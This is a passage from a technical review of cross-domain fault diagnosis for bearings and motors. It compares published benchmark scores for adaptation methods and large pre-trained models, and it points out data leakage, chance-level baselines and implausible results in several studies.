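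Zhao, Zio and Shen compared eight such methods in a 2024 benchmark, *Domain generalization for cross-domain fault diagnosis*. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, list the benchmark's Paderborn scores beside those of their own large model, TFC-MMFD. Each column below shows scores for an operating condition that the researchers left out of training. The middle column averages the benchmark's results for two conditions.

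| Method | 900 rpm | 1,500 rpm, 0.7 newton-metres | 1,500 rpm, 0.1 newton-metres | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on all other conditions | 32.5% | 76.9% | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| DANN | 38.8% | 75.0% | 98.2% | 71.8% |
| Deep CORAL (matches correlations between features) | 39.5% | 75.2% | 99.0% | 72.2% |
| TFC-MMFD | 64.9% | 89.3% | 94.2% | 82.8% |

Deep CORAL, the best method in the benchmark, beat plain training by only one percentage point. The other five methods did slightly or much worse than plain training. TFC-MMFD's advantage is largest at 900 revolutions per minute, probably because it receives the shaft speed and the calculated fault frequencies as inputs and so can separate the ring fault frequencies that nearly coincide at Paderborn's two speeds. Even these tests change only the speed or load, and the same bearings can appear in both the training and test data.

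### Large models on machines left out of training

Pre-training means fitting a large model to recordings from many benches before giving it a particular task. Fine-tuning then trains it briefly on labelled recordings from the new machine. TFC-MMFD, published in November 2026, is one of the most ambitious examples. It is built around LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. Other networks convert the vibration signal, images of its spectrum, a list of statistics and a description of the bearing into input the language model accepts.

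Zou and colleagues first mixed ten public bearing datasets and split the samples at random, with 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model scored 99.40%. They then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the other nine and tested on the one left out. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on five labelled samples per fault class from each of up to three operating conditions in the left-out dataset.

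| Dataset left out | Type of fault, before fine-tuning | Healthy or faulty, before fine-tuning | Type of fault, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western Reserve | 33.4% | 74.0% | 69.2% |
| Paderborn | 41.0% | 62.8% | 82.2% |
| JNU | 47.9% | 66.1% | 99.5% |
| MFPT | 47.7% | 71.6% | 100.0% |
| MAFAULDA | 41.6% | 65.4% | 60.1% |
| Xi'an Jiaotong | 20.3% | 68.0% | 95.6% |
| IMS | 43.9% | 68.6% | 75.0% |
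| HUST | 28.4% | 76.5% | 57.4% |
| SQV | 63.3% | 85.8% | 98.6% |
| SDUST | 30.9% | 91.2% | 65.8% |
| Average | 39.8% | 73.0% | 80.3% |

Average accuracy falls from 99.4% to 39.8% when the test machine is absent from training. Zou and colleagues say the model cannot yet diagnose a new machine reliably. They are more hopeful about telling healthy from faulty, but 73% accuracy on that task is a weak result. In the test set of their random split, 2,478 of 3,508 samples are faulty, so labelling every sample faulty would score 71%. The share of faulty samples varies between datasets. At Paderborn, where about 80% of the bearings are damaged, the model's 62.8% is probably worse than labelling every sample faulty.

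Fine-tuning doubled the average score for the type of fault, but the labelled samples it used came from the test dataset. The team balanced them by fault class and operating condition, not by bearing. The 45 Paderborn samples include 15 for each class. If the team used all of the healthy and single-fault bearings and drew at random, those 15 samples would cover about three quarters of the 11 or 12 bearings with each type of ring damage and nearly all of the six healthy ones. Most test samples would then come from bearings the model had been tuned on. The 82.2% score is a fair estimate for a plant that has already recorded labelled faults in most of its bearings, but not for new bearings.

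*YOTOnet* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) has a narrower task, which is to tell inner-ring from outer-ring damage, without a healthy class. The network has several small sub-networks and a selector that chooses which of them process each signal. The researchers used five public datasets, training the network on four and testing it on the fifth.

The reported F1 scores appear to equal plain accuracy. Some simplified versions of the network score exactly 0.3202 on the Cleveland data and 0.3471 on MFPT, which are the shares of inner-ring samples in each dataset (2,149 of 6,712 and 126 of 363). A classifier that labels every sample "inner ring" would get these accuracies. The table therefore includes the accuracy of always choosing the dataset's more common class.

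| Dataset left out | YOTOnet | Always the more common ring | DANN | Deep CORAL | MixStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFPT | 0.986 | 0.653 | 0.224 | 0.274 | 0.464 |
| Ottawa | 0.907 | 0.500 | 0.248 | 0.380 | 0.498 |
| Xi'an Jiaotong | 0.749 | 0.735 | 0.486 | 0.338 | 0.007 |
| HUST | 0.582 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.254 |
| Case Western Reserve | 0.303 | 0.680 | 0.086 | 0.381 | 0.457 |
| Average | 0.705 | 0.614 | 0.270 | 0.320 | 0.336 |

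YOTOnet's results on the MFPT and Ottawa data are impressive because it was trained on no data from those benches. On the Xi'an and HUST data, it is only slightly better than always giving the same answer, and on the Cleveland data it is wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

The comparison with other methods is hard to believe. All 15 scores for DANN, Deep CORAL and MixStyle (which mixes signal statistics from different training sets) are below 0.5, the average for random guessing. MixStyle's score of 0.007 means that it got nearly every answer backwards. A mistake in how the researchers ran or scored these methods seems more likely than 15 real results below chance.

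After fine-tuning on 256 labelled samples, YOTOnet's average rises to 0.99. Wang and colleagues do not say how they separated those samples from the test data. The MFPT dataset has only 363 samples, so 256 of them would be 71%.

Raounak, L'Herminé and Zeng (2026), in *FreqCondNorm*, pre-trained a model with 1.4 million parameters on data from bearings, a gearbox and jet engines. They left out one dataset at a time and assigned each test sample to the class with the nearest average features. Accuracy was 82.1% on MFPT, 24.7% on the Cleveland data and 9.9% on the gearbox. They call this "zero-shot", meaning without labelled examples from the target, but the method needs labels to compute the average for each class. None of the other four datasets has gear faults, so the averages for the gearbox must come from its own labels.

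### Syn-Diag's test at a new motor load

*Syn-Diag* (Jia, Liang and Yu, 2025) combines a language model with a network that processes images of the signal's spectrum. Its test on the Case Western Reserve data illustrates transfer between loads. The test has 19 classes, one healthy and 18 faulty, such as "inner race fault at motor end with diameter 0.007 inches".

The researchers first pre-trained the picture network on seven labelled samples per class, drawn from the pooled data for all four motor loads. They then fine-tuned the whole model on five samples per class at one load, for instance at 1,772 revolutions per minute, and tested it on 1,834 samples from another, for instance at 1,750. Across all 12 pairs of loads, accuracy ranged from 95.97% to 98.58% and averaged 97.3%.

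The test load is supposed to be new, but the pre-training data included labelled samples from it. Changing the load also hardly changes the task. The model scored 98.2% on average when the researchers tuned and tested it at the same load, only about one point more than when the loads differed.

The larger problem is that each of the 18 fault classes comes from a single bearing, and the healthy class from a single pair. A model could score 100% by recognising the individual bearings, without learning anything about damage. Holding out a bearing would not fix this, because its class would then have no training examples.

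To test a model on new bearings, a researcher would have to group the faults into three types regardless of pit size, train on two sizes and test on the third. Knap and colleagues' unadapted models did far worse on such a split than when tested at a new load.

The experiment does show that Syn-Diag needs few labels. With one labelled sample per class at 1,730 revolutions per minute, it reached 98.1% at that speed, compared with 78.6% for an ordinary convolutional network with the same pre-training data. It would suit an engineer who wants to recognise known faults in known bearings.

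### Comparisons with stricter splits

Alsafari and Yafoz, in *Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis under Joint Fault-Severity and Load Shift*, published a benchmark in July 2026 that changes the size of the damage and the load together, which they call a double domain shift. They give each model 5, 10 or 20 labelled samples from the target and keep separate samples for validation and for the final test. They compared six models on the Cleveland and Paderborn data. Besides accuracy and macro-F1, they report Cohen's κ, which corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

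κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

A small network with 18,624 parameters was best in 15 of the 18 Cleveland tests. It beat Deep CORAL even though it has no component for matching distributions and Deep CORAL has one. With five labelled samples, its macro-F1 on the harder Cleveland target was 0.860. At Paderborn, with real damage as the target, the macro-F1 was 0.443 for the inner ring. For the outer ring, κ was below 0.06 for all six models, so with five labelled samples they performed close to chance.

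This differs sharply from the 82.2% that TFC-MMFD reached at Paderborn after fine-tuning. Pre-training on nine other datasets and the larger number of labelled samples (45 in all) may each explain part of the difference. Alsafari and Yafoz also required the model to transfer from tool-made to real damage, while Zou and colleagues balanced their labelled samples only across fault classes and conditions. Running TFC-MMFD on the double-shift benchmark would show how much the large model contributes.

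Silva (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Generalize Across Load?*, tested models on the current of a single motor with zero to four broken rotor bars, the metal bars that carry current in the rotor. No recording was split between training and testing. The models were trained at four loads and tested at four others, mostly in between. A small convolutional network identified the number of broken bars in 82% of recordings. MOMENT, a large model pre-trained on many kinds of time series, reached 59% with its weights fixed and 79% after fine-tuning on the training loads. Feeding MOMENT's output into a language model raised this to 82%, the same as the small network, but took about 500 times as long per window.

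No method worked when Silva trained at high loads and tested at low ones. Accuracy was between 22% and 40%, compared with 20% for guessing. Silva tried a simple form of adaptation, recalculating the network's internal averages from unlabelled test data, but the small network's accuracy stayed at 23%.

Adaptation can correct a distorted signal, but it cannot restore evidence of a fault that the recording barely contains. Broken rotor bars add a peak to the current's spectrum just below the mains frequency of 60 Hz. At the highest load, the peak is 4.7 Hz from the mains frequency, and its level differs by 17 decibels between a healthy rotor and one with four broken bars. At the lowest load, the peak is only 0.5 Hz away and the difference is 2.4 decibels.

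Raounak and colleagues also compared models on the Cleveland data. A small convolutional network scored 92.8%, ahead of two fine-tuned large models, MOMENT (81.8%) and RmGPT (81.5%), and slightly behind a third, NuTime (94.7%). Their own model scored 99.2%. They divided the data by run, so runs of one bearing at different loads can be on both sides of the split. This does not follow the advice of Vieira and colleagues, although Raounak and colleagues say it does.

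### The case for adaptation and pre-training

The best argument for these methods is that most tests of them on other machines are harder than the task a manufacturer faces. The machines in different public datasets differ in almost every respect, whereas two pumps of the same model line differ mainly in their transfer functions. TFC-MMFD's 40% on datasets left out of training therefore probably underestimates how well it would do on a second pump. Syn-Diag's 97% at a new load is probably an overestimate, because only the machine's load and speed changed.

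Variety in the training data also seems to help, and it can come from several laboratories. YOTOnet's average score on datasets it was not trained on rose from 0.53 with one training dataset to 0.61 with two, 0.64 with three and 0.71 with four. The size of the gain is uncertain because each average covers a different group of test sets, but the gain agrees with the finding at four benches that training on more bearings improves results on new bearings.

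Fine-tuning also takes little effort when labelled faults exist, and a fleet operator gradually collects them. Once a few pumps of a design have failed, the operator could use their recordings to tune a model for the rest. This is a better use of labels than in the tests above, because the tuned model would then work on other units. Berenji and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought nearly all of their 12 set-ups to high accuracy on a new bench, but they cut the recordings into overlapping pieces and divided the data 60 to 40, so pieces of one recording could be on both sides of the split. They also found that fine-tuning often lowered accuracy on the original bench, so an operator may need to keep a separate copy of the model for each design.

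The 20-pump trial outlined earlier could test all of these methods fairly. A researcher would choose every setting by holding out pumps from the other 19, adapt the model to the twentieth using only that pump's healthy recordings, and test it just once, at the end, on that pump's faults. Repeating this with each pump in turn would show how often adaptation helps and how often it harms. None of the studies above tested a method this way on several machines of one design.
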